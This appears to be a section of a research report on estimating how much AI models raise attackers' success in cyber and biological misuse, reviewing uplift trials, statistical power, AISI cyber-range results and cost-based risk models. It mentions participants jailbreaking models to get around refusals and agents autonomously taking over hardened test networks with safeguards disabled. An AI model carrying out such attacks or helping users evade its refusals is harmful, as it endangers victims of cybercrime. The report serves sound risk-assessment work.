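*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes an early trial in which Meta tested whether AI helped 62 of its employees with hacking. Half were experts in offensive security, and the rest had technical jobs but no security expertise. Each person spent an hour on a hacking challenge without AI, then an hour on a similar one with Meta's Llama 3 405B model. With the model, novices completed 22 percent more phases of the attack and experts completed 6 percent fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance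 could easily have produced either one.

Everyone used the model second, so the novices may have improved because they already had an hour's practice. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that some people may have hurried through the second hour to get to a meeting, which would have had the opposite effect.

OpenAI avoided the problem by randomising. In its study *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students answered research questions about biological threats. All of them had the internet, and a random half of each group also had GPT-4. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, because OpenAI made many comparisons and so required stronger evidence for each one. If it had tested only total accuracy, the difference would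 have been significant.

The experts gained more than the students, but this may reflect better model access as much as greater skill. The experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around refusals.

### RAND's hacking trial

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a larger trial on less skilled attackers, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants, some novices and some with technical backgrounds, attempted three complete attack chains. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

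On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The uplift in completing whole chains was generally not statistically significant, so the 18-point figure is a best guess with a wide margin of error. The gap between the two groups is only weak evidence that AI helps novices more.

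Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences were not significant either, and they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some slow novices finish when they would otherwise have given up, including their long times would understate how much AI sped novices up.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. Outside a trial, such help might increase the number of people who attempt an attack, which is a separate factor in the basic equation. A trial can't measure that effect, because the researchers decide how many people try.

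Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer them, and 40 percent of those needed three or more follow-ups. The results therefore probably understate the uplift from an equally good model without safeguards.

### Out of date on publication

RAND published the trial on May 28, 2026, and a rerun by some of the same researchers four weeks later. In the rerun, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands and write programs by itself. Claude Code, using Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they had to step in only when a process hung.

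The original trial was sound, but it tested the models of August 2025 as chatbots. Participants had to understand the model's advice, carry it out and work out what had gone wrong. By April 2026, when RAND did the rerun, the models were better and an agent could do all of this itself. The rerun changed both the models and how they were used, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

The UK AI Security Institute tracks the length of hacking tasks that a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the length would have quadrupled between August 2025 and the trial's publication. RAND took about five months to run the trial and another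 four to publish it, which is not slow for a study of this size.

The trial is still useful as a baseline. People without AI almost never completed the harder chains in eight hours, while in the rerun an agent could complete them with hardly any help. For someone who can operate the agent, the absolute uplift on those chains is therefore probably close to 100 percentage points. That figure applies only to these challenges, where nobody was defending the systems. The people running the agent were also RAND researchers, and Sperisen and colleagues note that some non-technical users may still find Claude Code daunting to install and run. In one case, an agent saved time by building on a break-in that a different model had left behind.

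Human skill still matters when people use AI agents. In *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 40 people tried to break into a test network. The researchers paired them by their experience of penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. They then gave one randomly chosen person in each pair access to Claude Code with a DeepSeek model. Everyone got into the outer part of the network within the eight hours allowed. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI reached the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it, an absolute uplift of 50 percentage points and a relative uplift of 4.3.

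The same agent working alone found 22 weaknesses, compared with an average of 5.6 for people without AI, but it never reached the internal network. Yu and colleagues ran it alone only once, so another run might have reached it. Still, an estimator shouldn't assume that a person with the model could achieve no more than the model alone.

### Plans on paper and work in a laboratory

In biology, AI has helped people much more with written tasks than with laboratory work. For its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25 percent on average, compared with 42 percent for people using Claude Sonnet 4 and 63 percent for people using Claude Opus 4. Both models were versions without safeguards. Anthropic calculated that Opus 4 raised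 scores by a factor of 2.53.

With such small groups, that ratio is very uncertain. Anthropic gives margins of 13 points around both the 25 and the 63. If these are standard deviations in groups of about nine people, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 3.6. Another problem is that the score measures the quality of a plan, and all the participants made critical errors. An estimator who multiplied an attacker's chance of success by 2.53 would be assuming that a better plan is one that works.

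The ratio also has a maximum, which depends on the control group's score. If the control group scores 25 percent, uplift can't exceed 4, even if all the other participants write perfect plans. That is less than the fivefold uplift that Anthropic said would create significant additional risk.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger effect on biology problems that can be solved at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

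The largest laboratory trial found much less uplift. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work on five laboratory tasks over eight weeks. On the main measure, completing all three core tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

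Both studies used models from the first eight months of 2025, with several models in common, so the gap between their results probably comes from the kind of work involved. A model can answer questions about a procedure but can't perform it. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. The models also made mistakes that novices would have had trouble noticing.

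### How many people a trial needs

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power, and call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 percent of the time. Under those conventions, the number of people needed is roughly:

> People per group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

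Here *p*₁ is the success rate without AI and *p*₂ is the rate with it. The number 7.85 comes from choosing 80 percent power and a 5 percent significance level. For a rise from 5 to 10 percent, the term in square brackets is 0.1375 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so each group needs about 430 people.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | About 80 |
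| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |

AI doubles the success rate in every row, but a trial needs more people to detect the doubling when success is rarer. This is a problem for misuse research because novices rarely succeed at serious attacks.

RAND had about 78 people per group. If 5 percent of people succeed without AI, a trial of that size can reliably detect an effect only if AI raises the rate to at least about 19 percent. RAND's trial could not establish even the 18-point gain for novices. If 20 percent of novices would have completed the easiest chain without AI, detecting a rise to 38 percent would take about 96 novices per group, which is more than RAND's novices and technical participants combined in each group.

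Hong and colleagues planned their trial carefully, but it had too little statistical power. They expected 18.8 percent of controls and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted lower rates of 12 and 27 percent, but these were also far too high. Given the controls' actual success rate, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from about 7 to 12 percent.

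Small trials can detect very large effects. If AI made no difference, a gap as wide as the 13 against 3 that Yu and colleagues found would occur only about three times in a thousand, by a calculation that ignores the pairing. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, was much less conclusive. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) compared five people with AI to five without it. Three of those with AI completed a harmless laboratory procedure at the first attempt, compared with one of those without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that wide would occur in about half of such trials.

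Researchers disagree about how strong the evidence should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a 0.5 percent significance level for new claims about cause and effect. This would make false alarms rarer but raise the number of people in the table from 430 to about 730. OpenAI argues that in tests of dangerous abilities, missing a real effect may be much worse than a false alarm. The stricter level makes sense for a claim that AI causes uplift, but OpenAI's argument is stronger for estimating risk, because a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how large the uplift could be.

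### What a null result leaves open

A small trial would probably give a null result, meaning no significant difference, even if AI helped quite a lot. A null result from a small trial is therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't help, and the confidence interval is more informative. On the main measure in the laboratory trial, people with AI succeeded 0.79 times as often as people without it, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Anyone estimating risk should use that whole range when calculating harm instead of setting the uplift to zero.

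Even a trial in which nobody succeeds can't rule out a lot of harm. Suppose that 78 novices try an attack with AI and all of them fail. Their true success rate could still be as high as 3.8 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. In the earlier example, 10,000 novices each made five attempts a year, and without AI they succeeded 50 times. At a success rate of 3.8 percent, they would succeed about 1,900 times.

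When no control participant succeeds, relative uplift is undefined because it would require dividing by zero. Suppose three of 78 people succeed with AI and none of 78 without it. Statisticians sometimes add half a success and half a failure to each group, which gives a ratio of 7. Adding a tenth of each instead gives a ratio of 31, so the result depends almost entirely on the arbitrary amount added. The absolute uplift is still 3.8 percentage points, although it is very uncertain.

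Researchers sometimes choose tasks that almost no control participant can complete. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend this because a task that most people can do without AI leaves little room for AI to help. Anthropic ran into that problem in a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that the pilot found no evidence of uplift, but that everyone did surprisingly well, including the people with only the internet. A very hard task makes any uplift easier to notice, but if no one in the control group succeeds, the ratio of the two groups' success rates can't be calculated. Researchers should therefore always publish the number of successes in each group.

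Researchers can also learn more from a hard task by recording how far each person gets. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. That suggests AI helped, even though it didn't raise the final completion rate. If people with AI still fail at the bottleneck step, their extra progress hardly changes the risk for now. But the next model might help with that step, and more people would then get far enough to benefit.

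### Who the participants stand for

Researchers usually match participants to a tier by skill, but attackers also differ from volunteers in motivation, time, teamwork and experience with AI. Matching on skill can be difficult too. The students in OpenAI's trial were older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, so it drew no strong conclusions about students in general.

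Volunteers take part for pay or to help with research. In the laboratory trial, 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. Some would-be attackers lose interest too, but the ones who matter most may keep trying for years. Ethical and security rules make volunteers even less like attackers. OpenAI, for example, accepted only people who passed a criminal background check.

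Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights tried to give participants a motive by assigning each one an attacker to play, with a life story and a path to extremism (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). Playing a character may help people think about what an attacker would want, but it can't make them willing to spend their savings or risk prison. Of the four types of weapon studied, the researchers confirmed a material uplift in planning only for radiological weapons.

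Most trials also give people far less time than an attacker would have.

| Trial | Task | Time per person |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Hacking | One hour without AI, one hour with it |
| OpenAI | Biology questions | Up to five hours |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Hacking | Eight hours |
| Yu and colleagues | Hacking | Eight hours |
| Anthropic | Planning | Up to two days |
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory work | 156 hours over eight weeks |

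On RAND's scale of operational capacity, even an amateur OC1 operation lasts several days. All three hacking trials gave people less time than that.

A short time limit can make a trial understate or overstate how much AI helps. If AI only makes people faster, a deadline can make it look as if AI lets them do something they otherwise couldn't. In one of the laboratory tasks, the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average. A shorter trial might have found a large uplift in success, and a longer one almost none. But if people can't do a task at all without AI, more time would help only those with AI.

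Time can also distort a comparison within the same group. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, some participants wrote a plan without AI on the first day and revised it with AI on the second. No group revised its plans without AI, so the extra day may account for part of any improvement.

Attackers often work in teams, while nearly all these participants worked alone. Teamwork could lower or raise uplift. A team may need AI less because its members already cover each other's weaknesses. But only one member has to be good at using AI for everyone to benefit.

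Of the factors that affect uplift, skill with AI may change fastest. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting as much from the models as they could have. Participants in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in how to use AI, but 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Attackers who practise for months and share what works would probably do better. This skill may also matter less as agents take over more of the work, and RAND's rerun needed very little of it.

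The control group is also a proxy, representing attackers who have no AI, though there may be few of those left. To measure what a new model adds, a trial would need to give the control group the best model that attackers already have. Anthropic's planning trial allows a rough comparison of this kind. People with Opus 4 scored 1.5 times as high as people with Sonnet 4, and 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet.

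### Why almost nobody tests the higher tiers

Most of these trials studied novices or people of moderate skill. Gupta and colleagues deliberately excluded skilled participants, and the UK AI Security Institute asked RAND specifically about lower-skilled attackers. Meta and OpenAI tested experts, but results from an expert working alone for a few hours are a poor guide to what a criminal group could do, let alone a state.

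A trial that represents those tiers would have to compare teams. An OC3 operation, typical of a crime syndicate, takes ten professionals and up to $1 million. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 5 to 10 percent would take about 860 such teams, or 8,600 professionals, and cost up to $860 million. At OC4, the level of a leading state's standard operations, the same trial would cost up to $8.6 billion. Detecting a larger effect would take fewer teams, but a state's hackers also rely on secret tools and access that no outside researcher could reproduce.

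Trials with experts can be dangerous. An expert working with an unrestricted model might produce something harmful, and everyone who takes part learns more about how to cause harm. OpenAI gave this as one reason for limiting its study to 100 people.

Competitions provide some evidence about skilled teams. The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day hacking contest. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less skilled teams did worse. RAND's trial had found weak signs of the opposite, with novices gaining most. But Hack The Box did not assign AI to teams at random, so the elite teams that used it may have been stronger to begin with.

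In the earlier invented example, skilled groups accounted for two thirds of the harm that AI added. Estimators have almost no trial results for attackers like these, so they usually have to rely on tests of the model alone.

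## Inferring uplift from tests of the model alone

When researchers test a model alone, they give it a hacking task and the tools to attempt it, then record how often it succeeds. They need no volunteers, and they can repeat the test whenever a new model appears. But the test measures only the model's success rate. To infer an attacker's uplift from it, researchers must also assume that the task matters to real attacks, that the attacker can reach the model and direct it, and that without the model the attacker could not do the task or would do it much less reliably.

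### From a score to an uplift

For a model that helps with one step of an attack chain, each premise corresponds to a term in a simple calculation:

> Absolute uplift = (chance of completing all the other steps) × (chance that the actor can reach and direct the model) × (model's success rate on the step − actor's own success rate on it)

The formula assumes that the model does the step better than the actor and doesn't affect the other steps. The table applies it to a model that scores 90 percent. The other inputs are invented, but they give the same success rates without AI as in the earlier example.

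| | Novices | Skilled groups |
|---|---|---|
| Own success rate on the step | 5% | 50% |
| Chance of completing all the other steps | 2% | 10% |
| Chance of reaching and directing the model | 50% | 90% |
| Attack succeeds without AI | 0.1% | 5% |
| Attack succeeds with AI | 0.95% | 8.6% |
| Absolute uplift | 0.85 points | 3.6 points |

The model is much better than the novices at this step, but the novices usually fail at the other steps, so the model helps them less than it helps the skilled groups. If the skilled groups could already do this step 90 percent of the time, the model would not help them at all.

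An attacker's chance of reaching and directing the model is hard to estimate from a developer's own figures. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of attackers who could use Astra may be higher or lower than the remaining 8.5 percent. Attackers can retry, and if each try were independent, ten tries at one request would have a 59 percent chance of getting at least one answer. But an attack may need many answers, and OpenAI sets stricter limits for accounts it considers risky.

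If a model finishes a task alone, its user needs little skill for that task. Failure is weaker evidence, because a model that fails alone might still be a great help to a person who can correct it, as in the trial by Yu and colleagues.

### Difficulty levels and time horizons

AISI grades its shorter hacking tasks by the experience a person would need to do them, from apprentice through practitioner to expert. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says expert-level tasks typically require more than ten years of experience. Many of the shorter tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. gentic.news reports that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 percent of AISI's expert-level challenges, compared with 68.6 percent for Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4 percent for GPT-5.4.

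The levels help with the third premise, because they indicate who could not have done a task before. A model that can do only apprentice-level work gives new abilities to novices and mostly saves time for everyone else, while one that does expert-level work could give new abilities to most criminals. But the levels grade only individual tasks. A novice whose model solves expert-level challenges does not become an expert attacker, because a real attack also requires choosing the right tasks, doing them in the right order and recovering from mistakes.

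AISI also measures difficulty by how long a task would take a human expert. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete with 80 percent reliability would take an expert 16 minutes. The researchers timed people on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

This measure has almost stopped working for the best models. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI can still calculate a figure only because it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. Without the limit, success rates are too high for the calculation.

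The token limit is also an unstated assumption about the attacker's budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on its simulated networks and found that performance would probably keep improving beyond that. An attacker with more money could therefore get better performance from the same model than tests with lower token limits suggest.

### Tests on simulated networks

On a cyber range, a simulated computer network, the model has to complete a whole attack instead of one task. AISI's first two ranges were The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a corporate network, and Cooling Tower, an attack on an industrial control system. In both, the model started inside a small, undefended network. A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of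 ten attempts.

AISI had planted weak points in those networks for the models to find, but it planted none in the next test network, Zero Energy. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing this network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The network represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software on each machine that monitors for attacks.

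The models started on a computer that could reach the network, but they had no passwords for it. AISI's only guidance was the goal, which was to take control of the research domain by recovering the hash (a scrambled form) of its main administrator's password. On December 1, 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had succeeded.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
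| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence of a high success rate on this network, although at 95 percent confidence the true rate could be as low as 78 percent. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them experimentally, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its other ranges.

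AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with either model. An estimator should apply them only to attackers who have a model this capable without safeguards, probably very few people for now.

Zorz explains that a misconfigured router also let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Zero Energy therefore mostly measures what happens after an attacker has gained a foothold. If outsiders gain one only once in 50 attempts, as in the earlier example, even a model that never failed afterwards would succeed in only 2 percent of attempts.

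The network also had no security team, human or AI, to respond to alarms. If defenders had a 5 percent chance each hour of noticing the intruder and ending the attack, a 15-hour attack would escape notice about 45 percent of the time, and a 43-hour attack about 11 percent. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, but against these defenders the faster one would succeed about four times as often. GPT-6 Astra may also be relatively weak at hiding. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, the model succeeded in every network attack simulation but averaged only 52 percent on tests of evading detection, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

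Other differences from a real company could make the test too easy or too hard. AISI switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was also small, ran entirely on the company's own machines and lacked the previous few months' updates. But it had no employees to trick and no forgotten old systems, which real intruders often exploit. AISI adds that a bigger budget, better software around the model or a person steering it could have improved the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

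### The objection that tests miss real-world risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that a capability test covers only part of a risk assessment. The test identifies something that could go wrong and gives some evidence of how often it might, but it doesn't show whether attackers will adopt the model or how much harm they will do with it. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) has a chapter on measuring both capability and risk.

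Lukošiūtė and Swanda's best example is phishing. The FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT had been released in November 2022 and researchers had shown that language models write convincing phishing emails. An industry group's count fell sharply that year, after a service offering free web domains shut down. This suggests that phishers were short of websites rather than well-written emails, in which case tests of email writing measured a step that wasn't holding attackers back. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also allow for another explanation, that attackers may have been slow to adopt the models.

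Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested three leading models of 2024 with 100 realistic requests for technical help of the kind an attacker might make. The models complied at least 90 percent of the time, and the best answered correctly 55 percent of the time. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk only moderate, because this sort of help sped up known methods for people who already had some technical knowledge, but did not greatly reduce costs or let one person attack many more victims.

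AISI's cyber ranges partly address the objection. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explains that the institute began building its own ranges because capture-the-flag challenges were too simple and unrealistic and seldom represented a defender's monitoring. A model that completes a whole simulated attack can't have scored well only because of a step that doesn't matter, which makes the first premise much safer. But testing a model on even a perfect copy of a company's network wouldn't measure how many criminals will use it, or against whom.

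The judgement of moderate risk is now out of date, for reasons that Lukošiūtė and Swanda anticipated. They wrote that they would worry more about a much more accurate open-weight model without safety training, or about widely available tools that automated a ransomware attack after the break-in. Open models have since become much better at hacking, and the latest closed models can take over a network by themselves. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's general objection still stands. They acknowledge that nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will adopt and that broad tests give early warning, but reply that researchers can't study everything and need a way to set priorities.

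The attacks of autumn 2026 also show that the third premise is not necessary for harm. Martin reports that the attackers used AI agents built for security testing, and that the NCSC thinks these tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The number of attacks rose anyway, as AI made them faster and cheaper. A calculation based only on success rates would not have accounted for this increase.

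### Costing each stage of an attack

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose measuring how much AI lowers the cost of each stage of an attack. They compare this to measuring inflation with a basket of goods, where the basket holds typical attacks and the prices are what each stage costs an attacker in labour and money.

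To find out which stages of an attack cost most, ten Google security experts estimated the resources needed to repeat 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet and WannaCry. They assumed a Google security expert of median skill would do the work without AI, and the researchers priced that person's time at $500,000 a year. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10 percent of the total resources. Weaponization, which means preparing the malware or other means of attack, was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 cases and took 36 percent of the resources on average. Reconnaissance came next, at 19 percent.

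The example below applies the survey's average shares, rounded, to an attack that would cost $100,000. The savings from AI are invented, and the last column includes the cost of using the model.

| Stage | Cost without AI | Saving | Cost with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | $19,000 | 50% | $9,500 |
| Weaponization | $36,000 | 90% | $3,600 |
| Delivery | $8,000 | 0 | $8,000 |
| Exploitation | $10,000 | 0 | $10,000 |
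| Installation | $3,000 | 0 | $3,000 |
| Command and control | $6,000 | 0 | $6,000 |
| Actions on objectives | $18,000 | 0 | $18,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | 42% | $58,100 |

AI cuts the cost of weaponization by 90 percent but the cost of the whole attack by only 42 percent. Weaponization is no longer a bottleneck, and the last stage, in which the attacker steals or destroys something, now costs the most. A model that cut the cost of installation by 90 percent would reduce the total by less than 3 percent, even if it scored very well on tests of installation.

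The saving can change which victims are worth attacking. If one attack in five succeeds, an attacker without AI needs $500,000 from each success to break even. With AI, $290,500 is enough. Companies that would pay $300,000 become profitable targets even though the chance of success hasn't changed, so AI also affects the number of attempts. Calculating the break-even point comes closer to predicting adoption than a test score does, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend economic measures for the same reason. They cite a finding by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that AI did tasks within its ability for about a thirtieth of the cost of human labour.

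Each tier of attacker needs its own cost baseline. A novice can't do a Google expert's work without hiring someone or buying a tool, while a state may already have the malware. The averages are also sensitive to single cases. The SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020 alone raised the average cost of the final stage from $16,500 to $525,000. Because the researchers chose attacks with exceptionally high impact, the shares may not apply to everyday crime.

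When Rodriguez and colleagues tried the method in early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges, including only one of the 12 hardest. They concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. The method still applies, although that result is obsolete. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, which would pay an expert earning $500,000 a year for about 40 minutes.

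### Tiers when the model does the whole attack

Sorting attackers by skill works because skill limits what they can do. RAND's rerun with agents had already suggested that this limit was weakening, and Zero Energy extends the result to a much better-protected network. OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cyber capability does not refer to the attacker. According to OpenAI, a model can reach it by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Constantin reports that AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold.

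The median GPT-6.2 Astra run would count as an OC1 operation, the lowest level on RAND's scale, if judged by the time and money it took, but original research against a hardened network belongs several levels higher.

If a model does the whole attack, everyone who can use it has roughly the same chance of success against a given target. In the earlier example, novices made 50,000 attempts a year against victims worth $50,000, and skilled groups made 10,000 against victims worth $200,000. Suppose an agent gives every novice the 5 percent success rate that the skilled groups already had, and doesn't help the skilled groups. All of the marginal risk then comes from the novices, who used to be the tier with the least expected harm. Their expected harm rises from $2.5 million to $125 million, which is more than the skilled groups' $100 million.

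Attackers otherwise differ mostly in money, access, intent and choice of target. Money determines how many attempts an attacker can make. At $168 per run, an OC1 budget of $1,000 pays for five runs, and an OC3 budget of $1 million pays for almost 6,000. Access determines who has a model without safeguards and who can get a foothold in the victim's network. Choice of target determines the harm per success, since the same agent could break into a small shop or a hospital.

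Lack of skill used to stop many people who might have liked to attack someone, so an estimator could leave most of them out of the calculation. Now the number of attackers depends more on intent, meaning how many people are willing to break the law and risk arrest. Intent is harder to observe than skill.

The attacker's skill will still matter. The Zero Energy test ended when the model recovered the password hash, but a criminal would still have to find something valuable, collect a ransom, launder the money and avoid the police. An experienced operator may also know when to stop an agent that is about to set off an alarm. Such skills probably matter most against well-defended targets, where AISI has the least evidence.

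An estimator can handle this while still sorting attackers into tiers by what they could do without AI. For attacks that the model can complete alone, the estimator gives every tier with access to it the same success rate from the foothold onwards, reduced to allow for defenders. The estimator also sets separate figures for each tier's budget, access to models and networks, willingness to attack, and the value of the victims its attackers would choose.

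## Combining the parts in one quantitative model

Combining the figures for each tier and factor takes only simple multiplication, but small disagreements about many factors can compound into a very large disagreement about the total. In the most detailed attempt so far, by the AI risk organisation SaferAI, human experts and simulated experts agreed closely on many individual questions, yet their estimates of the added risk could differ more than tenfold.

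### The arithmetic of attack chains

If an attack has ten steps and the attacker has an 80 percent chance of completing each one, the whole attack succeeds about 11 percent of the time. If an AI model raises the chance of completing each step to 90 percent, the attack succeeds about 35 percent of the time, more than three times as often.

The result is very different when one step is much harder than the others. Suppose nine steps each have a 95 percent chance of success and the tenth has a 1 percent chance, so the attack succeeds 0.6 percent of the time. An AI model that made the nine easy steps certain to succeed would multiply the overall chance of success by only 1.6, to 1 percent. Raising only the tenth step to 50 percent would multiply it by 50, to about 32 percent.

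Multiplying the chances of completing each step gives the right overall chance of success only if each one is the chance of completing that step after completing all the earlier ones. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and half of the attackers complete each step 90 percent of the time while the other half complete it 50 percent of the time. The average is 70 percent, and ten steps at 70 percent give a 2.8 percent chance of success. The true success rate is 17.5 percent, about six times as high, because the attackers who reach the later steps are nearly all from the more skilled half. Sorting attackers into tiers by skill removes much of this error.

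Attackers may also have more than one way to complete a step. If they can try two independent routes and each works half the time, at least one works 75 percent of the time. An estimator who counts only one of the routes will underestimate the attacker's chance of success.

### Nine scenarios

SaferAI's December 2025 cyber report extends this calculation to an annual loss in dollars. Murray and colleagues choose attack scenarios, break each into factors, estimate a baseline, pick indicators of AI ability, ask experts what those indicators imply, and simulate the total loss. Their attackers range from amateurs (OC1 on RAND's scale) to the top units of leading states (OC5).

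| Level | Victim | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Small firms and regional banks | Phishing, then redirecting invoice payments |
| OC2 | Small and medium-sized organisations with sensitive data | Theft and extortion using bought passwords |
| OC2 | Small and medium-sized firms | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals |
| OC3 | Banks, retailers and telecoms companies | Flooding services with traffic, sometimes for ransom |
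| OC3 | Small firms | Ransomware |
| OC3 | Large firms | Ransomware |
| OC4 | A regional electricity company | Sabotage |
| OC4 | A major electricity company serving several states | Sabotage |
| OC5 | A large weapons and aerospace contractor | Espionage |

The team favoured attacks that had been common and dropped unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking power grids. They also kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. This is a sensible way to limit the work, but as a result the proportion of scenarios showing uplift is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general.

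### A baseline for ransomware against small firms

The team's most fully documented scenario involves criminal groups of about ten people with about $1 million in resources. Each group is an "affiliate" of a larger criminal operation, which supplies the ransomware in return for a share of the ransom. The group breaks into firms with 75 to 250 employees through flaws in internet-facing software, then steals and encrypts their data.

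Nobody has counted these groups, so Murray and colleagues start with a larger population and narrow it down. They assume 700 affiliates worldwide, of which about 200 are groups of the right size. They estimate that 80 of those attack firms of this size, that 32 of the 80 both steal and encrypt data, and that about ten of the 32 get in through software flaws. The plausible range is one to 40 groups. The starting figure of 700 is a guess, based partly on one operation, LockBit, which had about 190 affiliates.

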